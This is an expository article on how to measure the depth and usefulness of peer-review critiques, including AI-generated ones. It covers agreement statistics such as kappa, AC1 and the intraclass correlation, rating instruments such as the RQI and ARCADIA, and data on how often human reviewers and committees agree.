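# Measuring the depth and usefulness of AI-generated critique with peer review quality research

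## What does it take to measure the quality of a critique?

In peer review, experts who had no part in a piece of research assess it. When an author sends a manuscript to a journal or conference, an editor asks a few researchers in the field to read it. Each writes a review describing what is wrong, missing or weak, often with a recommendation to accept or reject the manuscript. The editor then makes the decision. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), lets editors depart from reviewers' recommendations. It also encourages them to share the comments with the paper's other reviewers, who can learn from them. The authors read the reviews too, and usually revise the manuscript in response. The readers of a review therefore want different things from it, since the editor needs grounds for a decision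 and the author needs to know what to fix.

Editors and researchers have rated reviews since at least the 1980s. Superchi, González and colleagues (2019), in *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports*, found 24 rating tools from 1985 to 2017, including the Review Quality Instrument of the BMJ, a medical journal. None of the tools included a definition of quality.

That gap matters more now that language models write reviews in bulk. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of less than a dollar per paper (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). In October 2026, King and Worthington (2026) reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat expert human reviews on every measure they could construct.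 Nine days later, after going through the literature, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) concluded in *Is AI review better than human review?* that AI review is generally not better when you ask the authors or the reviewers, although AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria in the largest survey Li discusses, the AAAI one. Much of this disagreement is about measurement. King and Worthington relied on judgments from another AI model and from former journal editors, while Li gives more weight to the people who wrote or closely read the papers.

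A peer review is one kind of critique, a text that describes what is wrong, missing or weak in a piece of work. A criticism is a single point within a critique. AI models also write critiques of computer code and of other models' answers, and readers may depend heavily on these. In critique-based oversight, a person or a weaker AI model uses a critique from an AI model to help judge an AI system's work without being able to check all of it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that verifying a bug somebody points out is easier than finding it. But critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes in its account of earlier work, and a judge who cannot tell a good critique from a bad one may do worse with a critique than without one.

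### Four meanings of quality

Suppose a trial reports that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a reviewer objects that the analysis excluded patients who dropped out. Anyone with the manuscript can check whether the objection is true. Whether it matters depends on how many patients dropped out. If 2 of 400 did, it hardly matters, but if 90 did, the result may not hold. The reviewer might support the objection by citing the diagram that shows 400 patients at the start and 310 in the analysis, or might just assert the fault and leave the editor to look for the evidence. Finally, the objection may or may not lead to an improvement, such as the authors redoing the analysis or the editor rejecting a paper that deserved rejection.

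Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, built the first three of these questions into a rating scheme for individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists first marked each criticism as correct or not, where "correct" meant that the issue really exists in the paper and that the reviewer stated it clearly. They rated significance, on three levels, only for correct criticisms, and judged the evidence only for those of at least marginal significance. The scheme does not rate effect separately. The top level of significance is for a concern that the rater predicts would meaningfully improve the paper if the authors addressed it. Finding out whether they did address it, and whether the paper got better, requires a separate observation.

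Other researchers define quality by a review's effect. Superchi, Hren and colleagues (2020), in *Development of ARCADIA*, defined the quality of a review as the extent to which it helps editors make a fair decision and authors improve the manuscript, and 84% of the 431 editors and authors who answered the question agreed. The definition is attractive but demanding, because a rater can't judge quality from the text alone. To apply it strictly, a rater would need to know what the editor would have decided without the review. King and Worthington compared AI and human reviews on multiple measures but did not measure how much the subsequent revisions improved the papers.

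The meanings can also conflict within one critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of models that review code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe two critiques of the same faulty program. One describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and contains no explicit error. The second is better if only truth matters, but the first makes the more significant point, so any single overall score depends on an unstated decision about how heavily to penalize a false claim. McAleese and colleagues therefore had their raters score several features separately, including whether the critique caught a particular bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, before giving an overall mark.

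Another property, completeness, belongs to the critique as a whole. A reviewer can make ten criticisms that are each true, important and well supported, and still miss a paper's fatal flaw. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires critiques of video captions to be accurate, constructive and complete, with every error identified.

*Depth* is how far a critique engages, correctly and specifically, with the points on which the work's conclusions depend. It combines truth, significance and support, and a rater can in principle judge it from the work and the critique alone. A superficial review lacks depth because its comments are generic, unsupported or confined to minor matters. *Usefulness* is how far a critique helps an author improve the work or a judge reach the right decision about it. Deep critiques are often useful, but not always. An objection can be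 penetrating and still not help if the editor fails to understand it, while a list of typing errors has no depth but still helps the author correct the paper.

The literature does not use these words uniformly. Saunders and colleagues call a critique "helpful" if it points out a legitimate shortcoming, so their label mostly reflects whether the critique is true. A separate task in their set-up comes closer to measuring usefulness. In it, a model rewrites its answer using the critique, and one can check whether the new answer is better.

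### Scores, errors and what they can miss

EASE, the European Association of Science Editors, lists four options for who could rate a journal's reviews: the authors, the reviewers themselves, the editor, or outside researchers who go through past reviews. Each has an obvious handicap. Authors know the paper best but, as Li concedes, may prefer the review that asks them to do the least. Editors have less at stake, but Li complains that those in King and Worthington's study had not read the papers closely enough to judge scientific depth.

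Scores need to be both reliable and valid, whoever gives them. *Reliability* is how consistently different raters, or one rater at different times, give the same review the same score. If one editor gives a review 5 out of 5 and another gives it 2, the scale is unreliable. *Validity* is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A measure can be reliable without being valid. For example, any two people who count the words in a review will get the same number, but that number may have little to do with the review's depth.

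A more direct approach is to count errors. The *detection rate*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of known errors that a reviewer finds. If a researcher plants ten mistakes in a manuscript and the reviewer catches four, the detection rate is 40%. *Precision* is the share of a reviewer's criticisms that are correct. If a reviewer makes 20 criticisms and 15 are correct, the precision is 75%.

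Detection rate and precision are each easy to inflate at the other's expense. A reviewer who objects to everything will catch most of the planted errors, while one who only points out a misspelt heading will have a precision of 100%. McAleese and colleagues saw this trade-off in their models, whose longer critiques covered more real problems but were also more likely to contain invented ones and nitpicks. Detection rate also counts only the planted errors, so finding any other genuine flaw doesn't raise it. Precision does credit that flaw, but someone has to judge every criticism, and those judgments need checking too.

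### How much do two raters agree?

The usual check is to have two people rule on the same criticisms independently. Let *a* be the number that both mark correct, *d* the number that both mark incorrect, and *N* the total. Percentage agreement, written as a proportion, is

*p* = (*a* + *d*) / *N*

Some of this agreement comes cheap. Two raters who tick "correct" almost every time will coincide almost every time, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 are two coefficients that subtract an allowance for chance, *e*, and divide by the room that remains above it:

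coefficient = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

They differ only in the allowance. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the shares of criticisms that the first and the second rater mark correct, and *q* for the average of the two shares. In the formulas that Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) give in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the allowances amount to

kappa: *e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

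AC1: *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Kappa's allowance for chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify an item, and its allowance cannot exceed one half.

Now take two raters who each mark 92 of 100 criticisms correct.

| | Rater 2: correct | Rater 2: incorrect | Total |
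|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: correct** | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| **Rater 1: incorrect** | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The raters agree on 86 of the 100 criticisms, so *p* is 0.86. Kappa's allowance for chance agreement is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.853, so kappa is 0.007 / 0.147, or about 0.05, which is barely better than chance. AC1's allowance is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.147, so AC1 is 0.713 / 0.853, or about 0.84, which indicates very good agreement.

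This happens because the classes are skewed. If each rater had marked 50 criticisms correct, with the same 86 agreements split evenly between the classes, both allowances would be 0.5 and both coefficients would be 0.72. As more items fall into one class, kappa's allowance rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. Statisticians call a low kappa at high agreement the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one class holds more than about 60% of the items. Critiques usually exceed that share by a wide margin, because most criticisms reviewers make are correct.

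In the worked example, kappa is more informative than AC1 if the aim is to find false criticisms. The two raters marked 15 criticisms as incorrect between them but agreed on only one of these, and marking at random at the same rate would produce 0.64 such agreements on average. The raters are therefore close to useless for this purpose, but AC1 doesn't show it, because raters who assigned their labels at random, 92% of them "correct", would still get an AC1 of about 0.83. Kappa can mislead too. Wongpakaran and colleagues had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders, and one pair agreed that nine of ten patients did not have a particular disorder but disagreed about the tenth. AC1 was 0.89 and kappa was 0, which is hard to take at face value when the clinicians agreed on 90% of patients.

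Real ratings show the same split between kappa and AC1. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms in the study by Kim and colleagues, the two raters agreed on correctness in 85.8% of cases, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. On evidence they agreed in 88.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.86. On significance, where the ratings were spread over three levels, they agreed in only 59.9% of cases, and the coefficients were closer together, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because of the kappa paradox, and describe the agreement on correctness and evidence as "almost perfect". That label comes from a scale that Landis and Koch drew up for kappa, with cut-offs they admitted were arbitrary, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says it is inappropriate to apply the scale to AC1.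 The kappa of 0.28 implies that two raters labelling at random, each at their own rates, would have agreed on correctness about 80% of the time, so the scientists did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The safest way to report such data is to give the table of counts.

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 5, researchers often use an intraclass correlation. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) describe it in *Intraclass correlation* as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For reviews, this is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between the reviews rather than from differences between raters or noise. If the noise is as large as the real differences, the value is 0.5. One version of the coefficient ignores a rater who is always a point stricter than the others, and another gives a lower value in that case, so a figure reported without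 its version can mislead.

### Models as raters

Expert ratings are slow: the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours on theirs. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that rates reviews in place of experts. It receives the review, instructions and often the paper, and returns a score, a label or a preference between two reviews. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists LLM judges as one of four types of evaluation method, along with human ratings, comparison with a reference review and measures of single aspects.

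A judge of this kind needs the same checks as a human rater, and skewed classes cause problems here too. To measure how often two reviewers make the same criticism, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 65,704 pairs, and tested it on 164 pairs that people had labelled. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and 96.8% of the non-matching ones. But if only 30 in every 1,000 pairs truly match, a judge with this accuracy will flag about 26 of them along with 31 that do not match, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. Kim and colleagues corrected their totals with a standard formula that estimates the true share of matches from the share of pairs flagged. The formula does not identify which flags are false.

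It also assumes that the judge errs at the same rate everywhere, which may not be true of an LLM judge. King and Worthington give two reasons why an AI judge might favour AI reviews: models can prefer other models' text, and overall scores can reward fluent but generic prose. They had GPT-5.5 judge reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. Li is still not persuaded, and cites work arguing that AI models think alike. Kim and colleagues' study gives this worry some support, because its AI reviewers, built on models from three companies, repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did.

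## Which instruments rate peer reviews, and how well have they been validated?

A *rating instrument* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which an editor or an LLM judge can use to score reviews. The best-documented one is the Review Quality Instrument (RQI), which the BMJ has used since the 1990s. According to a review of 24 tools by Superchi and colleagues, four researchers and three editors developed the RQI from an earlier study's questionnaire, which was based on a literature review and interviews with editors. They discussed the questions, reworded some of them, and wrote guidance for raters. The other 23 tools came with no account of how they were developed.

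### The Review Quality Instrument

The RQI has eight questions, each with a five-point answer scale. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, reproduce the whole form, which they used to rate 800 reviews from three biology and medical journals. Wager, Parkin and Tamber (2006), in *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?*, rated 200 reviews for medical journals from the same publisher, BioMed Central. The table shows the first seven questions in short form, the labels at the two ends of each scale, and the average scores from the 2006 study.

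| What the question is about | Label at 1 | Label at 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Importance of the research question | Not at all | Discussed extensively | 2.34 |
| 2. Originality of the paper | Not at all | Discussed extensively with references | 1.87 |
| 3. Strengths and weaknesses of the method | Not at all | Comprehensive | 2.41 |
| 4. Writing, organisation, tables and figures | Not at all | Extensive | 2.39 |
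| 5. Constructiveness of the comments | Not at all | Very constructive | 2.73 |
| 6. Evidence from the paper for the comments | None substantiated | All substantiated | 2.18 |
| 7. Authors' interpretation of the results | Not at all | Discussed extensively | 2.28 |

Every average is below 3, the midpoint of the scale. Wager and colleagues noticed that reviewers did better on points that help authors, such as constructive comments, than on points that help editors choose between papers, such as originality. They attribute this to most reviewers having more experience as authors than as editors.

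The total score is the mean of the seven answers, so comments on the tables and figures count for as much as comments on the method. On five of the seven questions, the label for the top score also rewards quantity ("extensive", "comprehensive"). Suppose a reviewer of the drug trial from earlier makes only one point, that the analysis left out the 90 of 400 patients who dropped out, and supports it by citing the diagram and proposing a new analysis. A rater might give 5 for evidence, 4 for constructiveness, 3 for the method and 1 for each of the other four questions. The mean is 16/7, or 2.29, about what an average review got in Wager and colleagues' study, even though this review may have led the journal to reject the paper.

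Accounts of the eighth question conflict because it differs between versions. In version 3.2 it rates the review's overall quality, from "poor" to "excellent". Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, quote it from that version and report that the BMJ's editors routinely use it to score every review they receive. In version 4 the eighth question is about tone. The form in Kowalczuk and colleagues' paper also asks about tone, on a scale from "abusive" to "courteous", so it matches version 4, although the paper gives no version number. It is unclear which version is more recent. The numbering suggests version 4, but Wager and colleagues describe tone as a question from an earlier version that later disappeared, and *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of trials,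 describes the version with the overall rating as the last one. The seven-question mean excludes the eighth question in both versions.

The difference does matter when someone reports an "RQI score" without saying which kind. Rohmann and colleagues used only the overall question. BMJ editors scored reviews that doctoral students wrote before and after an 18-week course, and the average rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Of the scores for the BMJ's own reviewers of the same manuscripts, 30% were 5 and only 4% were below 3. Wager and colleagues reported seven-question means of 2.24 for reviewers suggested by the manuscripts' authors and 2.34 for those chosen by editors. A similar BMJ study, which they cite, found 2.58 and 2.64. A reader who treated all these scores as the same measure would conclude that doctoral students with no training review far better than the experts journals normally invite.

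Researchers often treat a difference of 0.4 points as large enough to matter to an editor, because it is 10% of the distance from 1 to 5. That threshold comes from work with the seven-question mean, and Rohmann and colleagues assumed that it also holds for the overall question. They call the students' improvement meaningful, though the mean rose by 0.36, just below the threshold, while the median rose by 0.5.

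### Agreement between RQI raters

Superchi and colleagues list high reliability statistics for version 3.2, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 between raters and 1.00 when raters scored the same reviews again, and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84.

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scales, and it gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the kind that Kowalczuk and colleagues used, two scores that differ by *d* points on a five-point scale earn

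credit = 1 − *d*² / 16

so a one-point gap earns 0.94, a two-point gap 0.75 and a four-point gap nothing. The rest of the calculation is the same as for ordinary kappa, with average credit in place of the share of exact matches.

Cronbach's alpha measures how far the questions in one instrument rise and fall together. For *k* questions it is

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

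If the questions were uncorrelated, the variance of the total score would equal the sum of the questions' variances, and alpha would be 0. With seven questions of similar spread, an alpha of 0.84 implies an average correlation of about 0.43 between pairs. That is enough to justify combining them into one score, but we can't tell from alpha what the questions have in common. It could be the quality of the review, its length, or the rater's general impression of it.

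Later users of the RQI have found lower agreement than the earlier 0.83. For version 4, two editors' weighted kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.67 across the seven questions. Some of that drop is expected if 0.83 describes the total score, because random errors partly cancel in an average. But the two raters in Kowalczuk and colleagues' study, both senior editorial staff, also reached only about 0.4 or a little higher on most questions. For one of the three journals, they decided beforehand what each score should mean, and agreement improved on six of the eight questions but remained moderate. On the single overall question, pairs of experienced BMJ editors in Rohmann and colleagues' study had weighted kappas of 0.49 to 0.53.

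When raters agree only moderately, a study's result can depend on who did the rating. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared a journal that publishes signed reviews with a similar one that keeps reviewers anonymous, and the signed reviews scored 5% higher (p = 0.042). When the raters' scores were analyzed separately, the difference was significant for one rater (p = 0.02) but not for the other (p = 0.39). The researchers sensibly warn that the difference may not be genuine.

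The worst agreement between assessors comes from a study in surgery. *A prospective study on an innovative online forum for peer reviewing* had two assessors use the RQI's seven questions to rate 115 conventional reviews and 100 reviews from an open online forum. Their kappas ranged from 0.06 to 0.33. On the question about evidence, assessor A gave the conventional reviews an average of 3.52, while assessor B gave them 2.08. These differences in strictness did not cancel out in the comparison between the two groups, even though both assessors rated both groups. Assessor A scored the conventional reviews 2.06 points above the online ones on evidence, while assessor B scored them only 0.45 points above.

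The human averages in the table above are therefore a poor benchmark for other raters' scores. A mean of 2.5 is above the average Wager and colleagues gave but below the average the surgical assessors gave. To compare AI reviews with human ones on this scale, researchers need the same raters to score both without knowing which is which, and should report each rater's results separately.

### Whether the reviewer is right

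A reliable score may still measure the wrong thing. Twenty people assessed whether version 3.2 of the RQI looked suitable (face validity) and covered what it should (content validity). Researchers also tested its construct validity, which is whether scores relate to other measures as expected. Criterion validity is a harder test that requires comparing scores with an accepted independent standard. Superchi and colleagues conclude that nobody had made this comparison for any of the 24 tools. The closest attempt, for a radiology journal's instrument, was a preliminary comparison of one editor's grades with the editor-in-chief's, which shows only that two editors have similar opinions.

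The other tools have less evidence to support them. Six consist of a single question about overall quality, and the other 18 have 4 to 26 questions. For 16 of the 24, the developers did not define the scores, so a rater might learn that 1 means "poor" and 4 means "excellent" but not what a poor review looks like. Only ten tools came with any evidence of reliability or validity. Researchers nevertheless used five of the tools to measure outcomes in randomised trials.

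Superchi and colleagues also sorted the questions in the 18 longer tools into nine domains, and no tool covered more than seven of them. Eleven tools have a question on whether the comments are detailed or thorough. Nine cover constructiveness, nine the relevance of the study, and nine whether the review helps the authors improve the manuscript. Seven cover whether the review arrived on time, which an editor can judge at a glance. Only one has a question on the reviewer's treatment of the statistical methods, which is hard to defend in medicine, where a paper's conclusions often depend on statistics that an editor can't judge so easily.

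Essentially none of the tools check whether the reviewer's claims are true. Correctness is not among the nine domains or their 11 subdomains. The closest question is on a form from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, where the editor rates whether the reviewer "commented accurately and productively" on the authors' interpretation of their data. This question combines accuracy and productiveness in one rating and covers only one part of a review. Some tools rate the reviewer's knowledge of the subject, but an expert can still make mistakes, such as misreading a table.

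The RQI has no such question either. *A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* notes that it records only whether a review deals with a topic, even if the reviewer's assessment is wrong. Question 6 offers some protection against inaccurate reviews, since a rater who looks up the evidence a reviewer cites may find that it isn't there. But the rater can also give full marks for examples that only look appropriate. Of the four meanings of quality set out earlier, the RQI covers support directly, partly covers effect through constructiveness, and leaves out truth. It covers significance only as far as a rater chooses to consider it.

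The omission has a practical reason, which is that a rater can't check a reviewer's claims without reading the paper and knowing the field, and most editors of a general journal can't do that for every submission. In *Measuring Review Report Quality in Health Research*, a doctoral thesis on a newer instrument, Superchi (2020) uses coverage as a stand-in for quality, reasoning that reviews covering more aspects of a paper are generally better. Superchi acknowledges exceptions, such as a long review that gets something wrong and a short one that makes a single vital point.

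This assumption is reasonable for human reviewers, who have to spend time on a paper to find something to write about its originality, methods and limitations, but much less reasonable for language models, which can produce a paragraph on every heading with very little computation.

### One score or fourteen boxes

Some designers have tried to improve on the RQI by reducing the task to one judgment and carefully describing what each score means. Others have broken it into many small judgments that should each be easy to make.

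Landkroon, Euser and Veeken tested the first approach in *Quality Assessment of Reviewers’ Reports Using a Simple Instrument* (2006). Three editors of the Dutch Journal of Medicine each scored 247 reviews of 119 articles on a five-point scale that the journal *Obstetrics & Gynecology* had used for years. Unlike the RQI, this scale has a description for every point. A 5 is for a rare review that is comprehensive, objective and insightful, a 3 for a useful and reasonable one with less analysis or documentation, and a 2 for a very brief, superficial one that doesn't explain its verdict. The intraclass correlation was 0.62 between editors, and 0.66 to 0.88 when editors scored the same reviews again, which is good for a single question. If 0.62 is the reliability of one editor's score, averaging three editors' scores would raise it to about 0.83.

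The description for a score of 1 is less convincing. It is for reviews so bad that the journal should consider dropping the reviewer, and the possible reasons include bias, faulty reasoning, and total disagreement with the other reviewers and the editor. Including faulty reasoning is useful, because few other parts of these instruments lower a reviewer's score for being wrong. But a reviewer who alone notices that a trial's randomisation failed will disagree with everyone, and a rater who follows the description literally could give that reviewer the lowest score.

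ARCADIA is the most thorough attempt at the second approach. Its developers, Superchi and colleagues, also reviewed the 24 tools and proposed the definition of quality that most surveyed editors and authors accepted. They reduced the 132 questions from the older tools to 20 candidates, and 446 editors and authors rated how important each one was. A committee of five then merged overlapping items and added several that respondents had suggested. The committee dropped timeliness because some of the best reviews arrive late, and it dropped the reviewer's knowledge of the subject because a user of the tool would need enough expertise to judge it.

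The result is a checklist of 14 items under five headings: the importance of the study, its methods, the interpretation of its results, the reporting, and the character of the reviewer's comments. For most items the user ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The checklist has an item for statistical methods, which nearly all the older tools lacked, and others for the study's limitations and data availability. A survey participant took about five and a half minutes to complete it for one review.

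Superchi then tested the checklist in two ways, scoring each review by the percentage of applicable items marked "yes". In the first test, two researchers from the team rated 162 reviews of 60 *BMJ Open* manuscripts. The intraclass correlation between their scores was 0.57, but it fell to 0.34 after adjusting for review length, so much of their agreement came from both giving longer reviews higher scores. Cronbach's alpha was 0.58, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

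One result from this test does favour checklists. The two raters' average scores were 43.6 and 40.9 on the checklist, but 60.2 and 26.4 when they gave each review a free overall score out of 100. They agreed much less on individual checklist items. One rater judged the comments objective in 128 of the 162 reviews, and the other in only 28. On whether the reviewer had dealt with the completeness of the reporting, the first rater ticked "yes" 30 times and the second 88 times. The raters' totals were close partly because they disagreed in opposite directions on different items. They agreed fairly well on whether the reviewer discussed the study's contribution (kappa 0.54), but hardly at all on how well the reviewer wrote, as measured by objectivity (0.06) and clarity (0.03).

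The second test used outside editors and authors, as a journal would. Superchi invited 151 people, of whom 48 completed the task, and only 18 reviews had two raters. Scores should depend mainly on the review being rated, but in a model that combined checklist scores with free overall scores, the rater's identity accounted for 59% of the variation and the review itself for 15%. The sample is small, and each person rated only one review, so the model can't separate a strict rater from one who happened to dislike that particular review.

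Checklist scores correlated at 0.57 with existing RQI scores and at 0.72 with the free overall scores. Superchi takes this as support for the checklist's validity, but a correlation of 0.57 means the two instruments share only about a third of their variation. Neither instrument tests whether the reviewer was right. Many participants disliked the yes-or-no format, and one pointed out that "a reviewer could mention an item but do a terrible job". Superchi concludes that the checklist's measurement properties are "not entirely satisfactory" and recommends revising it, with clearer wording and perhaps graded answers, and testing the new version at working journals.

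### Is exact agreement the right goal?

Love, Messman and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, question whether low agreement should count against an instrument. They argue that experts bring different experience and priorities to a review, and that some of their disagreement reflects real differences of opinion about what good science is. If so, an instrument that forced every editor to give the same score would lose information. The researchers consider relative consistency more important, meaning that editors put reviews in roughly the same order even if one of them is stricter.

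Their holistic editor's scoring rubric is a single five-point scale with a description for each point, much like the one that Landkroon and colleagues tested. An ideal review assesses the paper's value to readers and its fit with the literature, considers whether the methods are appropriate, and gives the authors feedback that helps them improve. A review scores 5 if it does all this well enough to stand alone as the final evaluation of the paper. Four editors of an annual special issue on medical education tried the rubric on reviews of 47 manuscripts, pausing after the first 14 to discuss their differences and clarify the wording.

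On the journal's old scale, which had labels only at the ends, scores bunched around 4 and editors seldom gave a 1 or 2. With the rubric's new descriptions, they used the whole range. This is an improvement because a scale on which nearly everyone gets a 4 can't distinguish good reviewers from mediocre ones. However, the editors' regular discussions may have contributed as much to the change as the rubric's wording did.

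For 90 reviews, both the senior editor and one of three associate editors gave a score. The two scores were identical in 37.8% of cases, one point apart in 47.8%, and at least two points apart in the rest, about one review in seven. The rank correlation was 0.70, so the editors put the reviews in a broadly similar order. Love and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.795 and call it excellent, but that figure describes the average of two editors' scores. Most journals would have only one editor's score, for which the equivalent is about 0.66, or only good by the guideline they use. They also offer the 0.795 as evidence of relative consistency, which is odd because they chose the version of the coefficient that penalises differences in strictness between editors.

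Whether relative consistency is enough depends on the purpose. If one editor scores all the reviews to find the ten best reviewers, the editor's strictness doesn't matter. It matters when a journal sets a threshold, for example by no longer inviting reviewers who average below 3, because whether a reviewer is invited again then depends on which editor handled the papers. For the single-question scale at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, Superchi and colleagues list an intraclass correlation of 0.44 for reviewers and 0.24 for editors, so the editor's habits mattered roughly half as much as the reviewer's ability. The same problem arises when different people rate the human and AI reviews in a comparison.

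The argument from legitimate disagreement is also limited to matters of judgment. Two editors can reasonably differ over how much a paper's originality matters, but if they disagree about whether the authors left 90 patients out of the analysis, one of them is wrong. Instruments that don't rate whether a review's claims are true make all of review quality look like a matter of taste, when part of it is factual and raters should agree on that part exactly.

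### Agreement with the editor's decision

As evidence of validity, Love and colleagues compared each review's recommendation with the editor's decision to accept, revise or reject the manuscript, reasoning that a good review's recommendation should tend to match the decision. The two matched for 10 of 38 reviews with an average score below 3, 27 of 45 with an average score from 3 to 4.5, and all 7 to which both editors gave a 5.

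The problem is that the editors who scored the reviews also decided on the papers. The associate editor made a recommendation and the senior editor made the formal decision. An editor who thinks a paper should be rejected is likely to be more impressed by a review that gives good reasons for rejecting it than by one that praises it. A persuasive review may also have led to the decision it matches. The top score is reserved for reviews that could serve as the final evaluation, so agreement with the decision is almost part of what the scale measures.

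One result fits this suspicion. When Love and colleagues used both editors' scores together to predict whether recommendation and decision would match, each extra point from the senior editor multiplied the odds of a match by 2.3, while the associate editor's score added almost nothing. They attribute this to the high correlation between the two sets of scores, which is possible. But the senior editor made the decision, so this result would also be expected if editors rate reviews more highly when they agree with them.

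Even without this circularity, the test would reward reviewers for predicting the editor's decision, even when that decision is wrong. If an editor accepts a flawed paper over a reviewer's correct objection, the review counts as a failure. A fairer test would hide the recommendations from the raters and have other people make the decisions. An even better test would use papers whose flaws are already known.

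Reviewers can score equally well on the RQI even when their recommendations differ in how well they predict the editor's decision. At two of the journals that Kowalczuk and colleagues studied, about two-thirds of author-suggested reviewers recommended acceptance, and at most 5% recommended rejection. Other reviewers were much harsher, and their recommendations predicted the final decision better, yet the two groups' RQI scores were about the same. An editor who chose reviewers by those scores alone could not have known that one group was so much more lenient.

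## How consistent and how thorough are human reviews?

Researchers usually judge an AI critique by comparing it with human reviews of the same paper, so the comparison is only as good as those reviews. Editors often disagree about the quality of a review, and reviewers disagree even more about the quality of a paper.

### How often reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), the first meta-analysis of reviewer agreement, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so only about a third of the spread in reviewers' scores came from differences between manuscripts. In studies that used categories such as accept and reject, the mean kappa was 0.17. If two reviewers would agree on half of all papers by chance, a kappa of 0.17 means that they agree on 58.5%.

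An editor who averages several reviews gets a steadier score. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers' scores has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.34, three reviewers give 0.61, and it takes eight to reach 0.80. Few journals ask eight people to read a manuscript.

Bornmann and colleagues tested seven possible reasons why the studies varied so much, and only two mattered. Agreement was lower in studies with more manuscripts and in studies that described the scale the reviewers had used. Together these two factors explained 87% of the variation, and neither has much to do with reviewers. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement, and that failing to describe the scale is a sign of careless work. They conclude that the studies reporting high agreement are less credible. The true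 average may therefore be lower than 0.34, and a version of their model that gives large studies more weight estimates it at 0.23.

The other five characteristics, including the scientific field and whether reviewers knew the authors' names, made no detectable difference. I would not conclude much from this about those two, because only 7 of the 44 coefficients in this part of the analysis came from the natural sciences and only 3 came from journals known to hide the authors' names.

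### Two committees, one paper

Journals and conferences combine several reviews and discuss them, so agreement between individual reviewers doesn't measure how much the final decision depends on luck. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, measured this in 2014, when its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 25.9%.

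The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Each paper had two copies, and each copy had its own reviewers, area chair (who recommends a decision) and senior area chair. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. In the results below, "reject" includes 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

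| | Committee 2: accept | Committee 2: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee 1: accept** | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| **Committee 1: reject** | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| **Total** | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The 2014 figure was about 49%, which is the source of the well-known claim that half of a conference's accepted papers would change if the organisers reran the review process.

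For comparison, two committees that each accepted a share *a* of the papers at random would disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, and the second would reject 1 − *a* of those the first accepted. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so by chance alone the committees would disagree on 35.1% of papers, and each would reject 77.3% of the other's choices. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that, which gives a kappa of about 0.35, against about 0.31 in 2014. A paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. The decisions were far from random, but a rejection could still reasonably be put down to luck.

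The withdrawn papers make the agreement look slightly better than it was, because a withdrawn paper automatically counts as rejected by both committees. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. However, some authors put little effort into defending the copy with the lower scores, which may have increased disagreement. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers of the higher-scoring copy.

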